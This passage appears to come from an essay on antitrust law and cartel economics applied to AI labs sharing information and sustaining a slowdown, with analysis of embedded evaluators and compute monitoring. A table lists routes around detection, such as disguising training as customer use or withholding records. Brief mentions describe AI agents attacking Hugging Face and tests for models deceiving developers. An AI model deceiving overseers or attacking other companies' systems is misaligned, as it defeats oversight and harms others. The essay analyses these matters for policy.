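Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*, the Court allowed producers of about 70% of the flooring in question to exchange information. They too shared prices and stock levels, as well as average costs and freight rates. But the prices came from completed sales, the association's later reports did not identify individual members' figures, and buyers could also get the statistics. There was no evidence in the record that members discussed future prices at their meetings.

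*United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) involved much less information. Makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States occasionally asked a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and expected to answer similar questions in return. Prices were falling as new firms entered. The Court condemned the practice anyway, because there were relatively few sellers, the boxes were much alike, and a seller who knew a rival's price tended to match it instead of going lower. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the government had not shown any actual effect on prices, and the entry of so many new firms gives his objection some force.

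Makers of plasterboard checked price quotes with one another in a similar way, and the government prosecuted them as criminals. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court held that exchanging prices is not illegal per se, since it can sometimes make a market more competitive. The effect depends on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. The Court thought exchanging current prices posed the greatest danger to competition, and it rejected the firms' defense that they were checking prices to comply with another statute. But it ruled the convictions invalid because the trial judge had let the jury presume criminal intent from an effect on prices.

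In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court applied this approach to wages. Fourteen oil companies had allegedly used a consultant to compare their professional staff's pay and their budgets for future raises. The consultant pooled the figures, but sometimes combined data from as few as three companies. The companies met to discuss the results but did not show them to employees. Judge Sonia Sotomayor let the case go forward without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

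The flooring makers won mainly because their figures were about the past and their customers could see them. The hardwood producers shared similar figures but added forecasts, and someone urged them to act on what they learned. Labs that circulated training plans and then met to discuss whether the industry was moving too fast would look much like the hardwood producers.

### One meeting in the Netherlands

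On 13 June 2001, five Dutch mobile phone operators met and discussed, among other things, cutting the standard payments to dealers who signed up subscribers, with the cuts to take effect around September. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that even a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. If a firm stays in the market after hearing a rival's plans, courts presume that it took them into account unless it proves otherwise. An exchange can be a restriction by object if it removes uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a change that a firm is about to make, even if the firms did not discuss the prices that consumers pay.

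A planned training run is a change of this kind, with its start date, size and purpose corresponding to the timing, extent and details. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors nearly cover this case, since the exchanges they treat as restrictions by object include those about current and future production capacity, intended commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A one-way disclosure can also be enough under the guidelines. If one lab's research director describes the next run to a rival's employee over dinner, the rival is at risk unless it makes clear that it does not want the information or reports the disclosure to the authorities.

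The guidelines set out the Commission's view and do not bind the courts. They allow many exchanges of information, such as benchmarking that helps firms become more efficient. But they restrict labs more than American law does, because an American plaintiff who relies on the exchange alone normally has to show harm to competition.

### Chicken, pork and rent

American enforcers have returned to the subject in two large cases. Agri Stats, a data company, collected prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems and sent the processors reports that ranked each against its rivals, often by name. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes how a processor could look up a particular cut of chicken, learn that its price ranked fifth out of six, and see how much more it would earn at the average price. Participating processors made more than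 90% of US broiler chicken sales, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that when Agri Stats marked a processor's price as low, the processor was nearly twice as likely to raise it as to cut a price marked as high. Agri Stats had suspended its pork and turkey reports during private lawsuits, so Rysman could also compare prices before and after. Allowing for other factors, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when the reports stopped. These effects are large given that nobody agreed on a price, but the estimates come from one side's expert and no court tested them at trial. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) describes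 how Agri Stats argued that no empirical evidence showed market-wide price increases and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking. The judge refused to end the case on those grounds. The trial would have been the first in decades to focus on a federal enforcement action against information exchange.

Instead, the parties announced a settlement on 7 May 2026. Agri Stats must stop issuing sales reports and most figures for individual companies and plants. Its remaining data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if they reflect production decisions, and it must offer most of them for sale to meat buyers too. Agri Stats already has to follow these terms, but the judge must still decide whether they serve the public interest, and no decision had been reported by early December. *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers’ US pork price-fixing claims* (Vickers, 2026) reports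 that, in a separate private case, direct purchasers of pork won final approval of their own settlement with Agri Stats in September.

RealPage, a software company, recommended rents to competing landlords using confidential data from all of them. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) bases its settlement with RealPage on the principle that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' confidential data. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use such data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, and RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

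State litigation continued after the federal deal. North Carolina told WSOC-TV that its case was still going, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states have urged the court to reject RealPage's argument that the deal disposes of their claims. Renters' class actions against RealPage and many large landlords ended in October, when the court approved nearly $360 million in settlements. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a lawyer who called this "not the final word necessarily". Because both federal cases settled, neither produced a ruling on exactly how much information sharing is too much.

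### What makes information risky

Four features make an exchange more likely to weaken competition, and the example of the giant run helps to explain each of them.

**The information concerns the future.** Lab B changes its plans because of what lab A will do, and A's last training run matters only as a clue to the next one. How quickly information becomes outdated depends on the industry. The RealPage settlement uses a 12-month cutoff because most leases last a year, whereas AI labs may replace a model within a few months. Disclosing the size of a run is probably harmless once the lab has launched that model and announced its successor, but not while the run is still going.

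**The information concerns a particular firm.** Firm B needs to know about firm A, so an industry average is less useful to it. But averages give little protection when there are few firms. If four labs report only their combined planned computing power, each can subtract its own share, and if two of the others have publicly paused, the remainder is the last lab's plan. Under the Agri Stats settlement, a company related to Agri Stats that publishes meat prices can add a new product category only if at least five processors contribute and none of them has more than half the sales. Four frontier labs would not meet the five-contributor minimum.

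**Only rivals can see it.** Customers who knew A's plans could use them too, for example by refusing to sign a two-year contract with B just before A's launch. The Justice Department calls it "a significant red flag" when firms consider information too sensitive for the market but not for their closest competitors. This test works poorly for some safety information. A lab that finds a way to make models explain how to build a weapon has good reason to warn its rivals without telling the public.

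**The information is commercial.** A flaw in a safety filter doesn't help a rival decide how much to spend. But technical information can also be commercial. The size of the AdBlue tank was a technical matter, yet by discussing it, each car maker learned how hard the others would compete. Computing power is also both technical and commercial, so a better test than the label "technical" is whether a rival would change its budget, schedule or prices after hearing the information.

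The ratings below apply these features to what labs might share. They are rough judgments, since no court has ruled on any of these items for AI.

| Information | Past or future | Use to a competitor | A safer way to share it | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Present | Little, beyond fixing its own models | With developers who need to fix them, and publicly after the fix | Low |
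| Incidents | Past | Little, if customers' details are removed | Through a regulator or safety body | Low |
| Dangerous-capability results | Past for released models, future for others | Shows how good an unreleased model is | Before launch, only with a tester or government | Low after launch, high before |
| Safety methods | Mostly past | Saves it research costs | Publicly | Low, unless labs agree to do no more |
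| Computing power for the next run | Future | Shows the quality and cost of the next model | With a regulator | High |
| Start date of the next run | Future | Shows when the next model will arrive | With a regulator | High |
| Launch date | Future | Shows when to launch or cut prices | With customers and rivals at the same time | High in private, lower in public |
| Price | Current or future | Shows what price it has to beat | With everyone, once customers can buy at that price | Highest |

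Safety methods deserve their low rating, but the Justice Department mentioned a risk in its statement on Agri Stats that applies to them. If rivals can copy a better method at once, a firm has less reason to invest in finding one. The car makers' shared smog patents had the same drawback. Sharing safety research still seems worthwhile, since a lab also benefits when its rivals avoid a disaster.

Computing power is the hardest item in the table because it is among the riskiest facts to share, yet a safety coalition could not enforce a limit on the size of training runs without knowing how large they are. The labs themselves would not necessarily need to know, because a regulator could check the runs without passing the figures on.

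Felstead's proposals for legal reform show how the distinction can get lost. American law already protects joint research from the per se rule, but not exchanges about costs, sales and prices that the research does not reasonably require. In 2015 Congress went further for cybersecurity and exempted companies from antitrust law when they share threat indicators and defensive measures. Felstead favours a similar exemption for AI, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, which would cover information "relating to a frontier model risk" that firms share to prevent or reduce the risk. This category is broader than cyber-threat indicators, because almost any fact about a large training run relates to a frontier model risk. The draft would let the government seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct, but explicitly excluding start dates, launch dates and prices from the exemption would be safer.

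### What labs already share

The main channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not among them. In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that sharing is voluntary and that the Forum worked out the scope of the sharing with the firms' experts and lawyers.

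The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and the ability to act without human control.

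The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. None of the categories includes training schedules, computing budgets, launch dates or prices. Most of the shared information belongs in the safest rows of the table, and the exchange is clearly modeled on cybersecurity, where banks and power companies have long warned each other about hackers.

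Capabilities of concern need more care. The Forum's announcement of the agreement used the phrase "capability advances", which sounds much more like product news. If a lab warns the others that an unreleased model can break into hardened networks on its own, they also learn that the lab has a very good coding model on the way. The members have at least considered how widely to share results. For tests of biological risk, the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three tiers: results for the public, for trusted experts only, and to be kept private. A developer can also tell a government agency about a new capability, an option the Frontier Model Forum (2026) discusses in a brief on information sharing. This is probably the better route before launch, because an agency has no competing product. Felstead notes that few details of how the exchange works are public,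 so outsiders can't check whether members keep to its categories.

Disclosure laws mostly require developers to reveal information at launch or afterwards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The office keeps individual reports out of public records and must publish anonymous, aggregated summaries from 2027.

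The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which it may well know before training ends. The Commission publishes a list of such models but has to protect trade secrets. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also made companies report planned training of very large models to the US government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In each case the plans went to a public authority and not to rivals.

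Even without a law requiring disclosure, rivals can use building permits, power contracts and satellite pictures to estimate roughly how much computing power a lab will have next year. These sources do not show how the lab will divide that power between training its next model and serving customers, so a lab that disclosed the split would give its rivals new information.

### The intermediary as filter or hub

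An intermediary could collect the risky facts and pass on only what safety requires, as California's emergency services office is due to do with incident reports. But Agri Stats and RealPage were also intermediaries. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals coordinate through a firm in the middle, the hub, without dealing with each other directly. The landlords signed separate contracts with RealPage, but the government argued that they broke Section 1 by agreeing to use software designed to align rents. A hub can be liable even if it sells nothing in the market. The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that organised meetings and handled data for several cartels, and the Court of Justice upheld its liability in 2015.

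An honest intermediary can still make an information exchange more useful for collusion. The Justice Department warned that information poses more risk when competitors trust it, for instance because a third party has audited it. Agri Stats took its data directly from the processors' accounts and generally required them to report every plant, so no processor could hide a discount. Anyone designing a system to verify training runs would want the same features, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would have them.

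Passing on less information does not solve the problem if the intermediary works for the firms. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) studied an intermediary that knows the state of demand and chooses what to tell colluding sellers to maximise their joint profit. Colluding firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, because undercutting then brings in more profit. The intermediary's best policy is to report the exact level of demand when it is below a cut-off, and otherwise to say only that demand is high.

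Suppose customers buy s − p units at price p and production costs nothing, so the monopoly price is s/2. If the intermediary reports only that demand is high, and s is then 10 on average, the firms charge 5. When s is 9, a fully informed monopolist would charge 4.5. Customers can therefore pay more than they would to a fully informed monopolist, because the firms don't know the exact value of s. This result undermines the idea that an intermediary is harmless as long as it reveals little, but it assumes identical products and an intermediary that serves its clients' joint profit, which may not describe RealPage.

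Even a message that reveals very little could soften competition between AI labs. An auditor might withhold all names, dates and sizes, and only confirm once a quarter that no lab has started a run above an agreed limit. In the example of the giant run, that confirmation would bring p down to zero. If the limit exists for safety, it needs this confirmation to work, and the auditor can't remove the effect on competition by withholding more information. The auditor can still withhold everything else, such as which lab is behind, what it is training and when it will launch. It is more likely to do so if a government appoints and pays it, and if it reports breaches to the government and not to the labs.

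### When knowing more breaks a cartel

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members learn about one another. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each firm secretly typed its sales, so that they learned only the total. Cartels in plasterboard and copper plumbing tubes sent their figures to an industry group or a statistical bureau, which returned only totals. All of these cartels were already breaking the law, so they are unlikely to have done this to comply with it.

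Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that more information helps a cartel catch cheats and set prices that suit market conditions, but also helps each member choose the best moment to cheat. Suppose one lab sells mainly to programmers and another mainly to consumers, and each tacitly leaves the other's customers alone. If the first lab entered the consumer market, it would gain $5 million in a slow quarter and $15 million in a busy one, with both equally likely. The price war that followed would cost it $12 million. When the lab can't tell which kind of quarter it is, it expects to gain $10 million and stays out, but if it can see from the other lab's sales that the quarter is busy, it enters.

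Their main result assumes that firms divide the market between them and that each has lower costs in its own part. It also assumes that each firm can tell when a rival enters its market without seeing the rival's figures, and can set its own prices without knowing demand elsewhere. Demand changes over time, so recent sales in a rival's market help a firm estimate what it would earn by entering. Under these conditions, extra information has little use except for cheating, and firms must be more patient to sustain collusion when they can see each other's prices and sales more precisely.

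The usual view holds in other settings. Related work by the same economists finds that full transparency is best for a cartel in some standard models, including one with linear demand where firms selling differentiated products compete on price. The evidence from real cartels is suggestive at best. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only a weak statistical link between dividing markets and sharing coarse data. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021), a study of a bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori, also provides some support.

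A company therefore can't prove its innocence by showing that it shared little information. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation often make this defence.

A shared limit on training fits the assumptions badly, because a lab notices when a rival goes after its customers but can't easily notice a secret training run. Sharing information about computing power would therefore make cheating much easier to detect, and on balance it would probably help labs hold back together, for good or ill. The temptation that Sugaya and Wolitzky describe would remain, though. If a rival knows that Anthropic will not start its next pretraining run until January, it can work out when speeding up its own training would give it the biggest advantage.

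## Monitoring, punishment and the gain from cheating

Every party to an agreement on joint restraint has a reason to break it. In the two-lab model of a capability ceiling, a lab earned 0.5 per period if both labs kept to the ceiling and 1/3 if both competed freely, but 0.75 if it broke the ceiling while the other kept to it. Whether the ceiling would last depends on how soon the other lab would detect the breach and how it could respond. Economists worked out this reasoning for price cartels, and most of it carries over to AI. The biggest difference is that a lab may keep its technical lead after its rivals discover the breach, whereas a petrol station that cuts its price loses its advantage as soon as a competitor matches it.

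### Catching a secret price cut

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms with few rivals want to collude and asked why many of them can't. He thought the difficulty was mostly a lack of information. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so the agreement has to be enforced. Enforcement mainly means detecting cheating, because once the other firms know about a price cut they will match it, and the cut will no longer be profitable.

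A cartel can inspect its members' accounts, but Stigler thought this gave only limited assurance. Otherwise it has to detect cheating by noticing when a member wins customers it shouldn't have won, but customers also change suppliers for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 at the same odds has good reason to stop playing.

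Stigler calculated how much extra business a price-cutter could win before a rival should become suspicious. With two sellers and buyers who return to their usual supplier 95% of the time, the limit is 6.9% of normal sales if there are 20 buyers but only 1.5% if there are 400.

AI labs have many customers, so a widespread secret discount would soon become known. A secret training run is harder to detect. A lab may launch only about five models a year, and any of them could be surprisingly good because someone had a clever idea. With so few launches to judge from, rivals would struggle to tell whether the lab had cheated.

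Another of Stigler's calculations is more encouraging for policing a ceiling. If each secret discount has a 1% chance of reaching a rival's ears, the chance that at least one of 100 discounts does so is 63%. Similarly, if 100 employees know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the run has a 63% chance of coming out. Whistle-blowers set off the investigations into the citric acid and lysine cartels, for example, according to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a study of 81 convicted international cartels.

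### How patient the labs must be

Detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. In Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, the punishment is a permanent return to competition. (A supergame is the same game played repeatedly.) The firms hold back until the market price drops below what it would be if everyone were holding back, and from then on they all compete. They need no contract if they are patient enough.

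The same reasoning gives a condition for the two labs. Let δ be the discount factor per quarter and T the detection lag in quarters, counted until the other lab's response takes effect. A lab that keeps to the ceiling earns 0.5 every quarter, which is worth

0.5 ÷ (1 − δ)

A cheat earns 0.75 for T quarters and 1/3 from then on, which is worth

(0.75 × (1 − δᵀ) + 1/3 × δᵀ) ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping to the ceiling pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

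δᵀ ≥ (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (0.75 − 1/3) = 0.6

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains each quarter before the other lab responds, and the bottom is how far its profit falls afterwards. A longer lag requires more patience:

| Detection lag | Lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.60 |
| 2 quarters | 0.77 |
| 4 quarters | 0.88 |

An established company should be able to meet these numbers. A firm with a quarterly discount factor of 0.97 values a dollar of profit next year at about 89 cents today. It would keep to the ceiling even if detecting cheating took four years.

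But few people in AI expect the industry to stay as it is for four years. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a breakthrough ends the arrangement, and that a lab's profits after the breakthrough don't depend on whether it had cheated. The discount factor is then effectively 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873. Since 0.873³ is 0.67 and 0.873⁴ is 0.58, restraint holds with a lag of three quarters but not four. If the chance of a breakthrough is 20%, the longest workable lag is two quarters. This is a problem for a safety coalition, because the belief that very powerful AI is close is a main reason for wanting a slowdown but also gives each lab less to lose by cheating.

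Stigler advised cartels that detect cheating slowly to set their price only a little above the competitive level, so that members have little to gain by undercutting. A capability ceiling is likewise much easier to sustain when it is less ambitious. If the labs allow themselves half of the improvement they would make under competition, each earns about 0.46, and a lab that cheats earns only 0.52. The condition for sustaining the ceiling loosens from δᵀ ≥ 0.6 to δᵀ ≥ 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.873, the labs can then sustain it with a detection lag of up to eight quarters instead of three.

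### Races that nobody started

In Friedman's theory, the threat works so well that no firm ever has to carry it out. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, thought this was only because his firms faced no uncertainty. In their model, firms can't see how much their rivals produce, only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak. The firms settle on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time before colluding again.

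No firm in the model ever cheats. Every price war starts because demand happened to be weak, and the firms know this. They punish low prices anyway, because cheating would otherwise be profitable. Edward Green and Robert Porter allowed that firms might arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but because it is so complicated, they found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

For AI labs, the uncertain signal might be a rival's surprisingly good benchmark score. Suppose an alarm goes off in a given quarter with probability a if both labs are keeping to the ceiling, and with the higher probability b if one is cheating. After an alarm, both labs race for K quarters and then return to the ceiling. Let X be how much more the arrangement is worth to a lab than racing forever:

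X = (0.5 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − δ + δa(1 − δᴷ))

A lab that cheats for a quarter gains 0.25 and makes an alarm more likely by b − a. It will therefore keep to the ceiling if

δ(b − a)(1 − δᴷ)X ≥ 0.25

Suppose the discount factor is 0.97, there are no breakthroughs, and an alarm goes off in 10% of quarters when neither lab cheats and in 60% when one does. The race after each alarm must then last at least five quarters to deter cheating. False alarms come on average once every ten quarters of restraint, so the labs spend a third of their time racing even if neither ever breaks the ceiling. If better verification cuts false alarms to 2% and raises the chance of detecting cheating to 90%, two quarters of racing are enough, and the labs race less than 4% of the time.

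False alarms about cheating help a price cartel's customers, since prices fall for a while, but in a safety pact each one restarts the race that the pact was meant to prevent. A safety coalition therefore needs more accurate information about its members than a price cartel does.

### A lead that outlasts the punishment

So far, a cheat has gone back to earning 1/3 once its rival responded. That is roughly right for prices, which a rival can match overnight, but nobody can match a better model overnight. Suppose that a cheat goes on earning L per quarter after the other lab has responded. The condition becomes

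δᵀ ≥ 0.25 ÷ (0.75 − L)

The right-hand side is 0.71 if L is 0.4, 0.83 if L is 0.45, and 1 if L is 0.5. Because the discount factor is below 1, δᵀ can't reach 1. A lab that still earns 0.5 or more after its rival responds is no worse off than if it had kept to the ceiling, so no amount of patience will stop it from cheating.

A lead that fades does less damage. Suppose the discount factor is 0.873, a cheat's rival responds after one quarter, and the cheat then earns 0.6 for four more quarters before dropping to 1/3. Restraint still pays, but barely. If the cheat earns 0.6 for five quarters after the response instead of four, cheating pays.

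A lab that secretly trains a better model can use it to build the next one, so AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead last. Amodei puts a drastic speed-up at around the summer of 2026.

Suppose that capability grows by 20% a quarter at any lab that works at full speed. One lab races in secret for two quarters while the other stands still, taking its capability from 1 to 1.44 while its rival stays at 1. The rival then finds out and starts racing too. A year later the cheat is at 2.99 and the rival at 2.07. The cheat is still two quarters ahead, but the gap in capability has doubled from 0.44 to 0.91. So AI-assisted research doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in months, but it makes each month of lead a larger gap in capability. A longer detection lag lets the cheat profit undisturbed for longer and also puts it further ahead when the race resumes.

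But followers can usually move faster than leaders, because they can read published research, hire the leader's staff and study its models once they are on sale. American labs have rarely been more than a few months apart, as Amodei has observed. That record is reassuring but not conclusive, because no leading lab paused during those years while another pushed ahead, and AI did little of the research for most of that time. A lead of a quarter or two in products on the market would probably fade. A lead would be more worrying if a lab kept its best model to itself and used it only to build successors, because rivals couldn't study or copy it.

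### What inspectors can see

Embedded evaluators are meant to look for this inside the lab. Amodei calls them the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable, and wants them to examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished product. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the most serious risks may arise while a lab uses a model internally, often long before release.

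The first evaluators have started work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

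On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged in September. He hoped it would become a pilot for that access.

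Inspectors could instead monitor compute. They could count the chips delivered to a data centre, meter its electricity, or read logs that show how many chips are working on the same job. They wouldn't have to notice every small diversion, because a large training run on few chips would be very slow. The run in the earlier example took 100,000 chips 116 days, and a lab that tried to hide it by using a tenth of those chips would need more than three years. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing text, as it does when it serves customers, so a lab could disguise this training as customer use. A lab could also improve its methods without using any extra chips.

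The value of each kind of monitoring depends on how early it gives rivals the news. Suppose that a lab secretly starts such a run on 1 January and could sell the finished model in July. The dates below are rough estimates:

| Source of information | When rivals might learn of the run | How the lab could avoid discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the model | July | Use the model only internally |
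| Leak by an employee | At any time, or never | Tell very few people |
| Meters on chips and electricity | January or February | Use an undeclared data centre, or disguise the run as customer use |
| Embedded evaluators | January, if they can report it | Withhold records, or redact the finding |

If rivals learn of the secret run only when the model launches, they need about seven months to launch their own. If they learn of it at the end of January, they can start while the secret run is still under way and launch about a month after the cheater.

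The evaluators at Anthropic probably see enough to notice a forbidden training run, since Anthropic gives them information on computing power and training. It is less clear that they could warn anyone, because Anthropic cites that information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and a published risk assessment would be a slow warning.

Karpf doubts that the arrangement will work. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill will either earn about as much as the lab's own staff, with the money coming from people who have a stake in the lab, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any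 authority METR has.

This is a serious objection to using evaluators in place of regulation. It is a weaker objection to using them to alert rivals to cheating, because a lab that expelled them would give its rivals strong reason to suspect it. The greater danger is that a lab quietly obstructs its evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a lab's decisions.

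### The auditors of the cardboard cartel

Price cartels have paid for similar services. Levenstein and Suslow found that 80% of the cartels they studied gathered information on members' sales, output or prices. In the European cartonboard cartel, most producers sent regular reports on orders, production and capacity use to Fides, a company in Zurich, which combined the figures and sent back totals. Members of a cartel in insulated heating pipes had their own auditors certify their annual sales and exchanged the certificates. For vitamin B2, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche simply watched Japan's official export statistics, since only one cartel member produced the vitamin there.

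Verification helps a cartel for the same reason that it helps a safety pact. The stability condition depends on profits, patience and the detection lag, not on the reason for the restraint. If inspectors cut the lag from seven months to one, the minimum quarterly discount factor needed to sustain restraint falls from 0.80 to 0.22. This would help sustain a capability ceiling whether it prevents a catastrophe or only saves the labs money.

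The evidence that monitoring makes real cartels last longer is weaker than the theoretical case. Levenstein and Suslow found that monitoring had no significant effect on the chance that a cartel would collapse on its own. But only about a fifth of the cartels did without monitoring, and they thought this was probably because of something particular about the information available in those markets.

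How much evaluators could help labs collude depends on what the evaluators report. Apollo proposes that they test specific safety claims that a developer makes. If an evaluator confirms that a lab's monitoring software covers every internal use of a model, rivals learn almost nothing about how fast the lab is moving. But if it confirms that the lab has started no training run above an agreed size, rivals can hold back too, as in the example of the giant run. A coalition that wants only better safeguards doesn't need confirmation about the size of training runs.

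### Punishments that don't restart the race

The punishment in the models of Friedman and of Green and Porter is a return to competition. Nobody has to organise it, because each lab has its own reasons to race once another has exceeded the capability limit. Customers would get better AI systems, but if the danger the limit was meant to prevent is real, the race would expose the public to it. A lab that sincerely feared the danger might also hesitate to resume racing, which would make cheating less risky for a lab that expected this hesitation.

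Some forms of retaliation would be worse than racing. A lab could drop its own safeguards to launch sooner, or release a powerful model for anyone to download so that the cheating lab couldn't charge much for its model. Either response would spread the hazard beyond the lab that broke the agreement.

Cutting the price of existing models is safer, since it takes money from the cheat without adding new capability. It would work best when the cheat's lead is small, because customers who need its better model will pay more for it. The other labs could also try to cut off the cheat's supply of chips or cloud computing, a tactic cartels have used. When some Canadian sellers of thermal fax paper refused to charge the recommended price, Mitsubishi tried to punish them by cutting off their supply. A joint boycott by rival labs would raise its own antitrust problem, whatever the cheat had done.

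A financial penalty can deter cheating even when no amount of patience would. Suppose a cheat still earns 0.5 per quarter after its rivals respond, with a discount factor of 0.873 and a lag of two quarters. A fine of 0.61, a little more than one quarter's profit under the ceiling, then makes cheating unprofitable. If the cheat keeps earning 0.6, the fine has to be 1.40, nearly three times that quarterly profit. The labs could arrange this themselves by leaving deposits with a third party, much like the penalty in Salop's example, but a contract between competitors to pay for exceeding a limit would give a prosecutor very clear evidence of an agreement.

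A government could fine a lab without any agreement between competitors. It could also order the lab to stop using the forbidden model until others had caught up, which would remove the lasting lead. Lawsuits by people harmed by a model would add to the pressure. In his November essay, Amodei wanted a federal law to leave such liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, but thought liability could not be enough on its own. One reason is that no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its value, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst outcomes. Legal penalties are the only punishments here that can outweigh a lasting lead without endangering the public or requiring a pact between rivals, but they depend on a law that doesn't yet exist.

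### Labs that would rather hold back

All of this assumes that a lab will cheat whenever cheating is profitable. The people asking for a slowdown can reply that they don't want to cheat, because they are afraid of what they are building and would gladly hold back if they knew the others were doing the same.

The model can represent this by counting harm to the labs themselves. Suppose that if one lab races, each lab expects to lose 0.3 through lawsuits, a backlash against the whole industry or a disaster that spares nobody. If a second lab joins in, the expected loss rises by only 0.1, because one reckless lab is enough for most of the danger. A lab that held back while the other raced earned 0.125 in the original model. Its results are now:

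| | The other lab holds back | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.50 | −0.175 |
| It races | 0.45 | −0.067 |

Each lab now does best by copying the other, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. Restraint and racing are both stable if each lab expects the other to do the same. With these numbers, a lab should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance that the other will. Restraint no longer depends on patience or punishment, but the labs do need good reason to trust each other, which embedded evaluators could give them.

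Some of what has happened fits this account. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any other lab had promised to follow, and Altman then made a similar pledge. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others adopt it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation of models. OpenAI also seems to have agreed to less in its contract than Altman pledged.

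Amodei thinks Anthropic's example has more force when the company is in the lead, but Mowshowitz pointed out that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Anyone who considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, as Mowshowitz does, won't think the stronger example is worth the extra speed.

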